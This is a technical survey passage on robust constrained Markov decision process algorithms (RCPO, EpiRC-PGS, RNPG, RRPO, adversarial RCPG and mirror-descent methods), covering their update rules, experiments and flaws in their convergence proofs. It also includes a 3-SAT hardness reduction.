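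The policy update becomes a short formula. Let $g$ and $h$ be the gradients of the predicted reward and constraint returns with respect to the policy parameters $\theta$, and let $H$ be the matrix of second derivatives of the average KL divergence. The first step is

$$\theta_{k+1/2}=\theta_k+\sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{g^\top H^{-1}g}}\;H^{-1}g.$$

If $u=b-F_c(\pi_k)$ is the current shortfall, negative for a policy with room to spare, the projection is

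$$\theta_{k+1}=\theta_{k+1/2}+\max\Big(0,\ \frac{u-h^\top(\theta_{k+1/2}-\theta_k)}{h^\top H^{-1}h}\Big)H^{-1}h.$$

The fraction is positive only if the first step leaves the predicted constraint return below the threshold. (The printed version has the signs for a cost constraint. Applied to a constraint return that should be high, it would push a violating policy further down.)

### The experiments

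Sun and colleagues tested RCPO on three small problems with KL uncertainty sets, running each algorithm five times. They compared it with PCPO and a similar method called CUP, which both trained under the nominal kernel with the constraint, and with R3C, the method of Mankowitz and colleagues. They also ran robust value iteration, which ignored the constraint, so its reward was an upper limit for the others.

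| Problem | Nominal dynamics | KL radius of the set | Threshold | Met the constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gambler betting on coin tosses | Heads 60% of the time | 0.1 | 2.5 | Only RCPO |
| Chain of 40 nodes | Moves the wrong way 10% of the time | 0.15 | 6 | All five |
| 4-by-4 frozen lake | May slip | 0.1 | 0.7 | Only RCPO |

These sets allow large changes in the dynamics. In the gambler problem, the player earns a reward of 10 for reaching a balance of 16 before going broke, and a KL radius of 0.1 lets the probability of heads fall from 60% to about 38%, which makes a favourable game unfavourable. RCPO met the constraint throughout training on this problem and earned nearly as much reward as robust value iteration. On the lake, where a successful crossing earns 200, RCPO earned more than PCPO and CUP. The chain is a weak test of safety because even the method that ignored the constraint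 satisfied it, but PCPO and CUP earned less reward there than robust value iteration.

R3C failed on two of the problems, which is consistent with the objection that robust evaluation with an ordinary update may not improve the robust return. But R3C also differs from RCPO in using a multiplier, so the failures cannot be attributed to the update alone. The comparison did not include the robust primal-dual method of Wang and colleagues, which follows the correct gradients. Including it would have tested more directly whether projection works better than a multiplier.

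The fourth test used Point Gather, a continuous task from the CPO paper in which a simulated point collects green apples and must avoid red bombs. The policies were neural networks with two hidden layers of 64 and 32 units, trained on batches of 50,000 steps with a constraint threshold of 0.1. Sun and colleagues then added Gaussian noise to the environment. RCPO earned much more reward than CPO, PCPO and CUP, and its trained policy met the constraint. CUP violated the constraint so badly that Sun and colleagues omitted its constraint results. The test shows a benefit of robust training, but it doesn't show that RCPO is better than other robust methods, because none of the three competitors was designed for uncertain dynamics. Random noise is a milder test than a worst-case kernel, and a policy that meets its constraint under such noise may still violate it under other dynamics in the uncertainty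 set.

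## Epigraph search, RNPG and RRPO: methods without multipliers

A multiplier method follows a weighted sum of gradients, and this sum can vanish at a bad policy when the reward and the constraint have different worst-case kernels. Epigraph search, RNPG and RRPO avoid the sum by improving only one robust return in each round. Epigraph search and RNPG minimise costs, so they require each robust constraint cost to stay at or below a limit $b_n$.

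### Searching for the lowest reachable cost

Let $f(\pi)$ be the robust objective cost of a policy, and let $h(\pi)$ be the largest amount by which any of its robust constraint costs exceeds its limit. The paper in which Kitamura and colleagues proved that Lagrangian gradients can cancel also proposed an alternative. It looks for the lowest target $y$ that some feasible policy can reach:

$$\min_y\ y\quad\text{subject to}\quad \min_\pi\max\{f(\pi)-y,\ h(\pi)\}\le 0.$$

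Optimisation textbooks call this the epigraph form. The maximum is zero or less exactly when the policy costs no more than $y$ and meets every constraint. The algorithm, EpiRC-PGS, finds the lowest target by bisection:

1. The outer loop sets $y$ to the midpoint of an interval that contains the lowest cost.
2. The inner loop looks for a policy that reaches this target. In each round it finds the largest of the excess over the target and the constraint violations, and takes a projected gradient step that lowers only that one.
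3. If the inner loop brings the maximum down to zero, the outer loop keeps the lower half of the interval. Otherwise it keeps the upper half.

In the two-state example, which uses rewards, the target is a robust reward return that the policy must reach. With a threshold of 1/9 and an initial interval from 1 to 2, the search first tries 1.5, which is reachable. The next target, 1.75, is too high, since every policy misses either the target or the threshold by at least 0.014. The targets 1.625 and 1.6875 are reachable, and 1.719 is not. After ten halvings, the interval is less than 0.001 wide and contains 1.70, the reward of the best policy. The bisection finds this policy, although no fixed multiplier selects it. It succeeds because the shortfall in reward rises with the probability of $a_1$ while the shortfall in the constraint falls, so the larger of the two has only one minimum.

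Kitamura and colleagues claimed that EpiRC-PGS finds a policy whose cost is within $\varepsilon$ of the best and that violates no constraint by more than $\varepsilon$, after on the order of $1/\varepsilon^4$ robust policy evaluations, ignoring logarithmic factors. They assumed a robust policy evaluator and a nonzero chance of starting in every state, but not rectangularity or a zero duality gap. They presented the algorithm as the first guaranteed to find a near-optimal policy in a robust constrained MDP.

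### RNPG: one objective without a bisection

Every new target in a bisection requires another run of the inner loop. A single mistake by the outer loop can also discard the half of the interval that contains the answer, which is a risk when the program estimates robust costs from samples. Ganguly, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees*, replaced the search with one problem:

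$$\min_\pi\ \max\{f(\pi)/\lambda,\ h(\pi)\}.$$

Here $\lambda$ is a large fixed number. If the policy clearly violates a constraint, $h$ is the larger term and the algorithm reduces the violation. Once the policy meets every constraint, $h$ is zero or negative and the algorithm reduces the objective cost.

The solution of this problem may still violate a constraint, but by no more than $f(\pi^\star)/\lambda$, which is the value of the maximum at the best feasible policy $\pi^\star$. In the two-state example, let the objective cost be 2 minus the reward return. With $\lambda=50$, the solution takes $a_1$ 44.5% of the time instead of 47.1% and misses the threshold by 0.0057, just under the bound of 0.006. A designer can remove the violation by tightening every limit by a small margin $\xi$.

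The algorithm, Robust Natural Policy Gradient (RNPG), starts with equal probabilities for all actions. In each round it evaluates every robust cost, picks the largest term and updates the policy in every state by

$$\pi_{t+1}(a|s)\ \propto\ \pi_t(a|s)\,e^{-\alpha Q(s,a)},$$

where $Q$ contains the action values of that term under its own worst-case kernel. It returns the policy with the lowest maximum found during training.

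Ganguly and colleagues state that RNPG returns a robustly feasible policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best objective cost after on the order of $1/(\xi^2\varepsilon^2)$ rounds. The theorem has three assumptions besides an accurate evaluator:

- **Slack:** the best feasible policy satisfies every constraint with at least $\xi$ to spare.
- **Overlap:** for some $\beta<1$, every kernel in the set satisfies $\gamma P(s'|s,a)\le\beta P_0(s'|s,a)$, where $P_0$ is the nominal model.
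- **Uniform optimum:** one policy minimises the maximum from every starting state.

The slack assumption is much stronger than Slater's condition, which requires only that some policy have slack. If the best feasible policy has slack, all policies close to it are also feasible, so it is a local minimum of the robust objective cost. With an (s,a)-rectangular set and a starting distribution that covers all states, every local minimum of a single robust cost is global, so the constraints do not raise the lowest achievable cost. In most problems of interest, the constraints do raise it, and the best policy meets at least one limit exactly, as in the two-state example.

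A second theorem drops the slack assumption. It allows violations of up to $\varepsilon$ and requires on the order of $1/\varepsilon^4$ rounds.

The overlap assumption severely restricts the uncertainty set. Each transition probability must stay below $1/\gamma$ times its nominal value, so it can rise by no more than about 11% when the discount factor is 0.9 and about 1% when it is 0.99. Ganguly and colleagues did not enforce this condition in their experiments.

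They compared RNPG with EpiRC-PGS on four small problems with KL sets, using $\lambda=50$ throughout and no margin $\xi$. EpiRC-PGS tried ten targets with 100 policy updates each. The run times in seconds on a desktop computer were:

| Problem | RNPG | EpiRC-PGS, $\gamma=0.9$ | EpiRC-PGS, $\gamma=0.99$ | EpiRC-PGS, $\gamma=0.995$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| River swim | 48.6 | 190.5 | 228.7 | 290.2 |
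| Random MDP | 78.4 | 290.2 | 316.2 | 453.1 |
| Frozen lake | 160.3 | 453.7 | 561.5 | 620.1 |
| Garbage collection | 177.1 | 344.9 | 400.1 | 489.5 |

RNPG was about two to four times as fast as EpiRC-PGS at a discount factor of 0.9. The comparison gives only one RNPG time per problem, so the larger ratios at higher discount factors are harder to interpret.

In the river problem, a swimmer moves between six islands, earns rewards only at the two ends and faces more dangerous water downstream. RNPG was the only method that found a feasible policy for this problem. On the random MDP, with 15 states and 20 actions, RNPG met its constraint and earned more reward than EpiRC-PGS. A variant with projected gradient steps was also faster than EpiRC-PGS, which suggests that most of the time saved comes from removing the bisection. Ganguly and colleagues also built a version for large state spaces. When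 tested on balancing a pole on a cart, that version was the only method that met the constraint.

### RRPO: switching between reward and constraint

Rectified Robust Policy Optimization (RRPO), which Ma and colleagues proposed in the paper that established the duality gap, maximises rewards. It adapts CRPO, a method for a single kernel that improves a violated constraint if there is one and the reward otherwise. Near the boundary of the feasible set, CRPO can keep switching between the two, and it does not record which feasible policy earned the most. RRPO therefore stores the best feasible policy found so far and its robust reward return $d_0$. In each round it evaluates the robust returns and compares them with the thresholds, allowing a tolerance $\delta$:

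- If a constraint return is below its threshold, RRPO takes a step to raise that return.
- If the policy meets the constraints but its reward return is below $d_0$, RRPO takes a step to raise the reward.
- If the policy meets the constraints and reaches $d_0$, RRPO stores the policy and sets $d_0$ to its reward return.

Each step multiplies the action probabilities by an exponential of the robust action values, as in RNPG.

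The printed algorithm leaves out a step in the last case, where it changes $d_0$ but not the policy. If followed literally, it would never change the policy again, because the same case would apply in every later round. The convergence proof assumes a reward step in these rounds, as in CRPO.

With that step included, the theorem states that after $T$ rounds the stored policy's robust reward return is within

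$$O\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt T}\right)+\frac{4\ell}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,c$$

of the best feasible policy's. The diameter $c$ is the largest total variation distance between two next-state distributions that the set allows for the same state-action pair, and $\ell$ measures how fast visitation distributions change with the kernel. The tolerance $\delta$ must be at least as large as this error, so the policy may also miss its thresholds by that much. The theorem assumes accurate robust action values and requires every policy to visit every state with at least some minimum probability under its worst-case kernel.

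More training removes the first part of the error but not the second. At a discount factor of 0.99, which Ma and colleagues used in their experiments, the second part is $40{,}000\,\ell c$. This exceeds the highest possible return of 100 whenever $\ell c$ is above 0.0025.

In the first RRPO experiment, an agent crossed a 4-by-6 grid to a target, with a penalty for hitting obstacles or the boundary. Every move succeeded in training, but each move had a 20% chance of slipping in the test. Non-robust CRPO learned the shortest path, which runs close to the obstacles. RRPO, trained with a 2-norm uncertainty set, learned a longer path that met the constraint even when moves could slip.

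In the Mountain Car problem, a car has to climb out of a valley, and the constraint cost rises whenever its speed exceeds 0.06. The test raised gravity from 0.0025 to 0.003. Both methods learned to reach the goal under normal gravity, and RRPO had a much lower constraint cost under the stronger gravity. Ma and colleagues describe both solutions as feasible, so the test shows that RRPO has a larger safety margin, but not that only RRPO can meet the constraint. They chose the radius of the uncertainty set, 0.0002, by hand from five values. Larger radii made the policy too cautious, and smaller ones made it behave like the non-robust policy.

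The third test used a simulated running robot with a limit on energy use. The robot ran fastest when trained with a robust policy gradient method that ignored the limit, but it used too much energy. RRPO earned more reward than the robust primal-dual method while staying within the limit. All these results are averages over three runs.

### The withdrawn guarantee

The guarantee for EpiRC-PGS relied on a theorem that its inner loop has no bad stationary points. An erratum at the start of the paper withdraws that theorem and the paper's main result, which depends on it. The abstract still contains the original claim.

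Following a single gradient avoids cancellation only while one term is clearly the largest. When several terms tie, their gradients can still cancel when averaged, and the proof mishandled this case. The erratum gives an example with two gradients, $-1$ and $1$, and a variable that ranges from $-1$ to $1$. The largest product of the variable and either gradient is $1$, but its product with their average is always $0$.

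The search can reject every target even when some policy meets the constraint, as the three-state example with two kernels shows. Suppose the example's cost is a constraint cost with a limit of 0.3, and the inner loop starts from the policy that always takes $a_2$. The gradient steps stay close to that policy, whose robust cost is 0.505, so the search rejects every target. But the policy that always takes $a_1$ has a robust cost of 0.1, which meets the limit.

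If the evaluator is exact, any policy that the inner loop of EpiRC-PGS accepts reaches the target and meets the constraints. The inner loop can fail because no such policy exists or because the search got stuck. An engineer can therefore trust a policy that EpiRC-PGS has verified, but cannot conclude from a failed search that no better policy exists.

### Finding a feasible policy is NP-hard

The three-state example has a non-rectangular set, but restricting the method to rectangular sets would not restore the guarantee for problems with many constraints. In 2026, Kitamura and colleagues proved that deciding whether a robust constrained MDP has any feasible policy is NP-hard even if the set is (s,a)-rectangular and finite.

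The proof adapts the 3-SAT construction used for the unconstrained problem. In that construction, the agent passes through the state of one clause to the state of one of its three variables. Here the agent then stays in the variable's state forever, choosing true or false at each step. The adversary controls only the first move, which leads to a clause's state, so the uncertainty set is rectangular.

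Each clause has its own constraint cost. With a discount factor of 0.9, this cost is 0.909 per step in the clause's own state and in the states of its three variables, and it rises to 1 in a variable's state whenever the agent chooses the value that does not satisfy the clause. It is zero in all other states. The cost in the clause's own state ensures that the adversary sends the agent there. From that state the total discounted cost is at least $0.909/0.1=9.09$, whereas from any other clause's state the first step has zero cost and the total is at most 9.

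Each constraint cost therefore has its own worst-case kernel, which tests whether the policy satisfies one clause. A policy meets the limit of 8.18 on a cost only if it never chooses a wrong value for that cost's clause. A policy that follows an assignment making all clauses true meets every limit. If no such assignment exists, every policy exceeds some limit by at least 0.368. A method that could always find a policy with violations below 0.368 when a feasible policy exists would therefore solve 3-SAT.

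With one cost, rectangularity makes the problem easy because a program can improve the policy state by state, and lowering one state's robust value never raises another's. With several constraints, the highest violation comes from one cost over the entire run. In the 3-SAT construction, setting a variable to "true" may help with one clause and hurt with another, so the best choice depends on the agent's choices for all the other variables. Having several costs therefore makes the choices in different states depend on each other, as they do with a non-rectangular set of kernels.

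If the adversary could switch to a different cost in every state, the problem would be rectangular again and easy to solve, but the result would be far too pessimistic. For example, if one clause requires a variable to be true and another requires it to be false, the adversary could treat either choice as wrong.

The difficulty comes from combining uncertain dynamics with many constraints. Under a single known kernel, a linear program handles any number of constraints. With a rectangular set and only one constraint, robust value iteration finds the policy with the best robust constraint return, which shows whether a feasible policy exists. The proof needs one constraint per clause, so it does not show that finding a near-optimal policy is hard with only one or two constraints.

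It also applies only to policies that depend on the current state alone. An agent that remembered which clause state it had passed through could choose the value that clause requires, and so meet every limit even when no single assignment makes all the clauses true. These instances are therefore no obstacle to a method that searches over policies with memory.

### The step that fails in RNPG's proof

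RNPG minimises the same kind of maximum as EpiRC-PGS. If the objective cost is always zero, solving this problem means finding a feasible policy, so RNPG cannot be guaranteed to solve it in a polynomial number of rounds in general unless P = NP.

RNPG's theorem does not conflict with the hardness result, because the overlap assumption excludes the hard problems. The adversary can send the agent to any clause state with certainty, so the assumption requires the nominal model to give each clause state a probability above $\gamma$. These probabilities add up to at most 1, so there must be fewer than $1/\gamma$ clauses, which means only one when the discount factor is 0.5 or more.

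The theorem fails for another reason, which a problem with two places and two speeds shows. A drone takes off, and the wind carries it to a ridge or a valley. Each has a nominal probability of 50%, and a KL ball of radius 0.131 lets the adversary raise either probability to 75%. The drone then flies fast or slowly, and the flight ends. There are two constraint costs:

| Place | Speed | Battery | Noise |
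|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge | Fast | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Ridge | Slow | 0 | 1 |
| Valley | Fast | 1 | 0 |
| Valley | Slow | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The objective cost is zero, the discount factor is 0.5 and each constraint cost has a limit of 0.3. Flying fast on the ridge and slowly in the valley has a battery cost and a noise cost of 0.5 each, whichever state the wind leads to. After one step of discounting, both robust costs are 0.25. All three of RNPG's assumptions hold, because this policy has a slack of 0.05, it minimises the larger cost in every state, and no transition probability exceeds 1.5 times its nominal value, while the overlap assumption allows any ratio below 2.

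RNPG starts by choosing each speed half the time. The worst wind for the battery leads mostly to the valley and the worst wind for noise leads mostly to the ridge, so both robust costs are 0.3125. In both places, flying fast costs 0.5 more in battery and 0.5 less in noise than flying slowly. An update that reduces battery use therefore lowers the probability of flying fast equally on the ridge and in the valley, and an update that reduces noise raises it equally in both. The two probabilities stay equal, and among such policies the larger robust cost is never below 0.3125, so RNPG never finds a feasible policy.

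The proof goes wrong where it compares the current policy with the best one. It takes the current policy's largest cost, such as battery use, and requires the best policy's value for that cost to be no higher than the current policy's in any state. Ganguly and colleagues derive this from the uniform-optimum assumption, but that assumption concerns only the larger of the two costs in each state. On the ridge, the initial policy has an expected battery cost of 0.25 and the best policy has 0.5. The initial policy is worse there only because its noise cost is 0.75.

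With a single kernel, the proof would not need this comparison. It measures progress by the distance from the current policy to the best one, averaged over the states that the best policy visits. These states are the same in every round, so progress can be summed across rounds. With uncertain dynamics, the worst-case kernel can change between rounds, and the weights of the states change with it. RNPG's proof replaces these weights with fixed ones from the nominal model, which is valid only if the difference between the two policies is non-negative in every state. In the flight problem, the difference is negative on the ridge and positive in the valley, and the two cancel under the nominal wind.

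Projected gradient steps, which keep the visitation weights, solve the flight problem. They reduce battery use mainly in the valley and noise mainly on the ridge, so the two probabilities separate and reach the best policy. The hardness result means projected gradient steps cannot efficiently solve every rectangular problem. Ghosh is an author of both the RNPG paper and the 2026 hardness paper, but the hardness paper does not discuss RNPG.

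### Why RRPO's bound survives

The weights also change between rounds in RRPO's proof, which accounts for this by adding an error term. The proof also measures progress with one fixed set of weights, and adds the most that the true weights could differ from them. That difference is at most proportional to the diameter $c$, and it produces the second part of RRPO's error.

The hardness result does not contradict this bound, because in the 3-SAT construction the bound is correct but too loose to give any information about the policy. The adversary there can choose between entirely different clause states, and $c$ is 1. At a discount factor of 0.9, switching between two clause states changes the visitation distribution by at least 0.09, so $\ell$ is at least 0.09 and the bound allows an error of at least 36, although no return can exceed 10. The bound is also uninformative in the two-state example,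 where it allows an error of at least 2.6 although no return exceeds 2.

A better proof could reduce the constant but could not remove the dependence on $c$. Like RNPG, RRPO updates the policy from action values without visitation weights, so in the flight problem it also keeps the two probabilities equal if they start equal. The larger robust cost then stays at least $\gamma c/4$ above its lowest possible value. With $c=0.5$ and $\gamma=0.5$, this is 0.0625, the difference between 0.3125 and 0.25. If the adversary can raise either probability only to 55%, $c$ falls to 0.1 and the remaining error to 0.0125.

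## Adversaries trained by gradient on the dynamics

Most of the methods above search for a worst-case kernel again whenever the policy changes. Another approach keeps one kernel and adjusts it gradually, making the dynamics harder as the policy improves. Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning (Pinto et al., 2017) popularized this idea. A second neural network applies small forces to a simulated robot and is rewarded when the robot does badly. The two networks take turns training, each against the latest version of the other. The method has no safety constraint, and it limits the forces instead of defining an uncertainty set.

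Bossens brought a trained adversary to robust constrained problems in 2023, as a repair of RCPG.

### One worst case for the combined signal

RCPG chooses its kernel for either the reward or the constraint, but updates the policy on a weighted sum of both. It also trains the policy against the full worst case from the first episode, which Bossens argues may be too hard for a policy that has learned nothing yet. A third criticism is that the kernel jumps suddenly when the ranking of next states changes.

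The first repair, RCPG with Robust Lagrangian, changes only the ranking of possible next states. It sorts them by their combined value $V_r(s')+\lambda V_c(s')$ and moves probability from the best to the worst. For a fixed multiplier $\lambda$, the problem is then an ordinary robust MDP with the signal $r+\lambda c$. The kernel now minimises the same sum that the policy update is designed to increase, and the update follows the correct gradient of that robust sum wherever the worst-case kernel is unique.

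In the two-state example, suppose the policy always takes $a_1$ and the values come from the nominal simulator. With a multiplier of 2, the combined value is 2.4 in $s_0$ and 3.2 in $s_1$, so the adversary favors $s_0$ by setting $p=0.75$, the worst case for the constraint. With a multiplier of 0.5, the values are 1.8 and 1.4, and the adversary sets $p=0.25$, the worst case for the reward. The ranking reverses when the multiplier passes 1, and the kernel jumps from one end of its range to the other.

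### A kernel that learns

Adversarial RCPG, the second repair, replaces the sorted list with a neural network. The network takes a state and an action and gives a probability for each next state. Before training begins, the program fits it to the nominal model. The program then draws every next state from this network and updates the network's parameters $\phi$ after each episode:

$$\phi\leftarrow\phi-\eta\Big[\big(V_r(s')+\lambda V_c(s')\big)\nabla_\phi\log P_\phi(s'|s,a)+\lambda_{\text{adv}}\nabla_\phi D(\phi)\Big].$$

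The first term makes transitions to valuable states less likely. It is a sampled version of the gradient step on the kernel described earlier. In the second term, $D$ is the average amount by which the kernel exceeds its permitted 1-norm distance from the nominal model. The multiplier $\lambda_{\text{adv}}$ rises when the kernel exceeds this limit and falls when the kernel is within it.

The program computes the gradient of $D$ on a fresh random batch of state-action pairs instead of the ones the agent has just visited. Otherwise, the adversary could lower the measured distance by steering the agent to states where the kernel is close to the nominal model, without changing the kernel elsewhere.

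A penalty of this kind does not always keep the kernel inside the uncertainty set, although Bossens reports that the kernels stayed within their limits in the experiments. The adversary can also be too weak. It uses the same step size as the policy and does not complete its search before each policy update, so it may lag behind and leave the agent training under dynamics milder than the worst case. Bossens proves that both learners follow the gradient of the Lagrangian, but not that they converge.

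### Results on an inventory and two grids

Bossens tested the method on an inventory problem and two 5-by-5 grids. A random policy first collected data to build the nominal model and 1-norm uncertainty sets with 90% confidence. Bossens then trained each algorithm in 20 runs of 5,000 episodes and tested the resulting policies under altered dynamics.

- **Inventory:** the agent buys items at 2.49, sells them at 3.99 and incurs a cost for buying more than a set limit. The test uses nine combinations of the mean and spread of demand.
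- **Grid 1:** the agent walks to a goal past six grey cells, each costing 1, with a budget of 3. Test 1A varies the chance that a move succeeds, and test 1B shifts the outcome of randomly chosen moves.
- **Grid 2:** four red cells cost 1 each and seven grey cells cost 0.1 each, with a budget of 0.4. Test 2A varies the chance of success. In test 2B half of the moves fail, and each failure sends the agent in a harmful direction.

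The score is the return minus 500 times the amount by which the constraint cost exceeds its budget. Higher is better.

| Test | Adversarial RCPG | Robust Lagrangian | RCPG, worst case for reward | RCPG, worst case for constraint | Not robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | −3,059 | 32 | −3,843 | −7,812 | −3,977 |
| Grid 1A | −77 | −191 | −4,826 | −200 | −134 |
| Grid 1B | −72 | −274 | −4,751 | −735 | −124 |
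| Grid 2A | −48 | −317 | −276 | −31 | −259 |
| Grid 2B | −1,437 | −1,451 | −1,825 | −1,259 | −1,682 |

Adversarial RCPG came first or second in every test, though for different reasons. Grid 1 gives the best evidence for gradual training. The three versions that sort next states never found a way to the goal there, and even the non-robust version beat them. The uncertainty sets were wide (radii between 0.25 and 0.7) because the program had collected only 100 episodes of data. Against such unfavorable dynamics, the sorting versions learned to stay off the grey cells but got no closer to the goal.

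On the inventory problem, the sorted robust Lagrangian did far better than the trained adversary. Bossens explains that in this problem every stock level can be reached from every other and demand is independent from step to step, so sudden jumps in the kernel do little damage.

The model for Grid 2 came from 10,000 episodes, and the radii were at most 0.085. The best version in both tests was the original RCPG with the kernel that is worst for the constraint alone. Bossens attributes this to the task, in which avoiding costs is harder than reaching the goal. The result also fits a weakness of the combined objective, whose worst-case kernel need not be the worst one for the constraint.

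The tests ran each policy greedily, always taking its most likely action. This can give misleading results for a constrained policy, because the best one may have to randomise. In the two-state example with a threshold of 1/9, the best policy takes $a_1$ 47% of the time. Its greedy version always takes $a_0$ and has a constraint return of zero.

### What a single kernel can miss

For any policy and any multiplier,

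$$\min_{P}\big[J_r(\pi,P)+\lambda J_c(\pi,P)\big]\ \ge\ \min_{P}J_r(\pi,P)+\lambda\min_{P}J_c(\pi,P),$$

because the right-hand side may use a different kernel for each return. For the policy that always takes $a_1$ and a multiplier of 2, the left side is 2.22 and the right side is 1.90. The single kernel is therefore less pessimistic.

The difference matters most when training settles down. Under any one kernel in the two-state example, the reward return and the constraint return add up to 2. With a multiplier of 1, the combined return is then 2 for every policy and every kernel, so neither the agent nor the adversary has any reason to change. The multiplier also stays where it is if the constraint return under the current kernel equals the threshold. With a threshold of 1/9, this happens whenever the agent leaves $s_0$ with a probability of 2/17 per step, and many pairs of policy and kernel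 have that property:

| Kernel at rest | Probability of $a_1$ | Constraint return under that kernel | Robust constraint return |
|---|---|---|---|
| $p=0.25$ | 16% | 0.111 | 0.038 |
| $p=0.5$ | 24% | 0.111 | 0.057 |
| $p=0.75$ | 47% | 0.111 | 0.111 |

All three policies pass the algorithm's check, but only the last is robustly feasible. In the first row, the adversary has converged to the kernel most favorable to satisfying the constraint, and the policy's true worst-case value is about a third of what the constraint requires.

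The optimal value of the Lagrangian problem is also misleading. With one kernel it is 17/9, or about 1.89, while the best robustly feasible policy earns 1.70. This gap of 0.19 is about seven times the gap of 0.027 with separate worst cases.

### Mirror descent for the policy and the kernel

Bossens and Nitanda (2025), in *Mirror Descent Policy Optimisation for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, kept the single kernel and aimed to add the convergence guarantees that Adversarial RCPG lacked. They used one kernel because separate worst cases for the reward and for every constraint need several simulators or several searches, whereas the combined objective needs one simulator with adjustable parameters. They minimise costs, so in the rest of this discussion a constraint cost must stay at or below a limit.

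Their algorithm extends PMD-PD, a mirror-descent method for a single known kernel. Each round has three parts:

1. The program takes several mirror steps on the policy. They lower the combined cost and include a penalty for moving far from the policy at the start of the round.
2. It keeps the policy fixed and takes mirror steps on the kernel until the combined cost is within a tolerance of its maximum. The adversary therefore gets time to catch up, unlike in Adversarial RCPG.
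3. It measures each constraint's violation $v_j$ (negative if there is room to spare) under the new kernel and sets $\lambda_j$ to the larger of $\lambda_j+\eta_\lambda v_j$ and $-\eta_\lambda v_j$.

In the first part of the next round, constraint $j$ has weight $\lambda_j+\eta_\lambda v_j$ instead of $\lambda_j$, so the latest violation affects the policy immediately, and the weight can never become negative.

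When the policy and multipliers are fixed, the combined cost is the cost of a single signal, so gradient steps over a convex rectangular set of kernels do not get stuck at a suboptimal kernel. Bossens and Nitanda show that, with exact gradients, the error after $t$ steps is at most of order $1/t$.

They state that the whole algorithm's average error falls to $\varepsilon$ after on the order of $1/\varepsilon^3$ samples, ignoring logarithmic factors. PMD-PD has the same rate without uncertainty. Halving $\varepsilon$ multiplies the sample bound by 8, compared with 256 for the sample-based robust primal-dual method of Wang and colleagues.

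The theorem assumes a softmax policy with a separate number for every state and action, an (s,a)-rectangular set, and some policy that satisfies every constraint strictly under every kernel. It treats the gradients for the kernel steps as given and counts those steps without the samples that estimating the gradients would take. It also assumes a small uncertainty set. In the preprint, the largest permitted 1-norm radius is of order

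$$\frac{(1-\gamma)^4}{2\gamma^2 m\log A},$$

where $m$ is the number of constraints and $A$ the number of actions. For one constraint, two actions and a discount factor of 0.9, this expression is about 0.00009. The hidden constant could be larger than 1, but the radii that Bossens derived from data in 2023 ranged from 0.03 to 0.9.

The size limit arises because the state weights that measure progress change whenever the kernel does, as in the proofs for RNPG and RRPO. The preprint's proof bounds the total effect of these changes by the distance between the first and last kernels. This bound would be right if the kernel moved in only one direction. It can fail when an adversary switches back and forth between two kernels, because the changes add up every round while the kernel ends close to where it began.

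One version of the preprint also gives faster rates for exact values, of order $1/T$ after $T$ rounds and exponential with an added entropy term. The proofs of these rates rely on the same imagined run as the mirror-descent paper by Wang, Xu and colleagues and have the same flaw. The abstract of the September 2025 revision mentions only the sample-based rate. A June 2026 preprint extends the approach to continuous time.

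### How the paper answers the single-kernel objection

Bossens and Nitanda acknowledge that each signal has its own worst case in the original problem. They argue that a policy that optimises the robust Lagrangian still meets each constraint in that constraint's worst case. The argument relies on the strictly feasible policy assumed above. It also uses complementary slackness, the rule that at an optimum each constraint either has a zero multiplier or holds with equality, so the penalty terms are zero.

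Whether this works depends on when the multipliers are chosen. The paper's objective is

$$\min_\pi\ \max_{P\in\mathcal{U}}\ \max_{\lambda\ge0}\Big[J_0(\pi,P)+\sum_j\lambda_j\,v_j(\pi,P)\Big],$$

where $J_0$ is the cost to be minimised and $v_j(\pi,P)$ is the violation of constraint $j$ under kernel $P$. Here the multipliers come after the policy and the kernel and have no upper limit. If a policy breaks a constraint under any kernel in the set, the adversary can pick that kernel and an enormous multiplier, which makes the objective infinite. If the policy is robustly feasible, the best multipliers are zero and only its robust cost remains. This objective is therefore the original problem with separate worst cases, written differently, and the claim about its solution is correct.

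The algorithm, however, doesn't evaluate that objective. Its multipliers are finite and change once per round, in response only to violations under the current kernel. In the ridge-and-valley flight with two speeds, for example, on which RNPG failed, the battery and noise costs add up to 1 at either speed in either place, and each discounted cost must stay at or below 0.3. The algorithm starts with the nominal wind and chooses each speed half the time, so both discounted costs are 0.25 and the two multipliers start out equal. Equal multipliers make the combined cost the same for every policy and every wind, so with exact values neither learner changes in this round or any later one.

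The algorithm thus finishes with a policy that comfortably satisfies both limits under the only wind it has used. Under the worst wind for either cost, that cost reaches 0.3125 and exceeds the limit, although another policy keeps both costs at 0.25 in every wind. The same failure would occur with a smaller uncertainty set if the limit were slightly above 0.25. This example contradicts the paper's comparison of algorithms, which lists the "global RCMDP optimum" as the point of convergence.

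Two of the three bounds in the preprint's theorem are consistent with this outcome, because they concern the average cost and the average constraint violation under the kernels that the adversary produced. The third bound concerns the robust objective, and its proof substitutes the current multipliers for the worst ones. An engineer can guard against the failure by running an additional, separate kernel search for each constraint at the end of training. Only this final check loses some of the convenience of a single simulator.

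### Tests with neural networks

Bossens and Nitanda built a neural-network version, MDPO-Robust-Lag, for larger problems. They compared it with related policy-gradient methods on three tasks, training each algorithm ten times.

The first task is balancing a pole on a cart while keeping the cart's average speed below 0.15. The adversary can change each coordinate of the expected next state by up to 0.5% or 5%, depending on the coordinate. The other two are inventory problems, one with a single kind of stock and the other with three. The tests moved all uncertain parameters away from their nominal values at once, in every combination of directions and at eleven distances.

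The next table compares training with and without an adversary by the lowest score in any test environment after the longer training runs. The score is again the return minus a penalty for violations. "Augmented" means the policy update uses the weight $\lambda_j+\eta_\lambda v_j$, as in the theory.

| Task | Ordinary multiplier, no adversary | Ordinary multiplier, adversary | Augmented, no adversary | Augmented, adversary |
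|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | −17.8 | 12.3 | −28.3 | 13.1 |
| Inventory, one kind | −939 | −1,118 | −939 | −940 |
| Inventory, three kinds | −5,469 | −5,526 | −4,664 | −3,118 |

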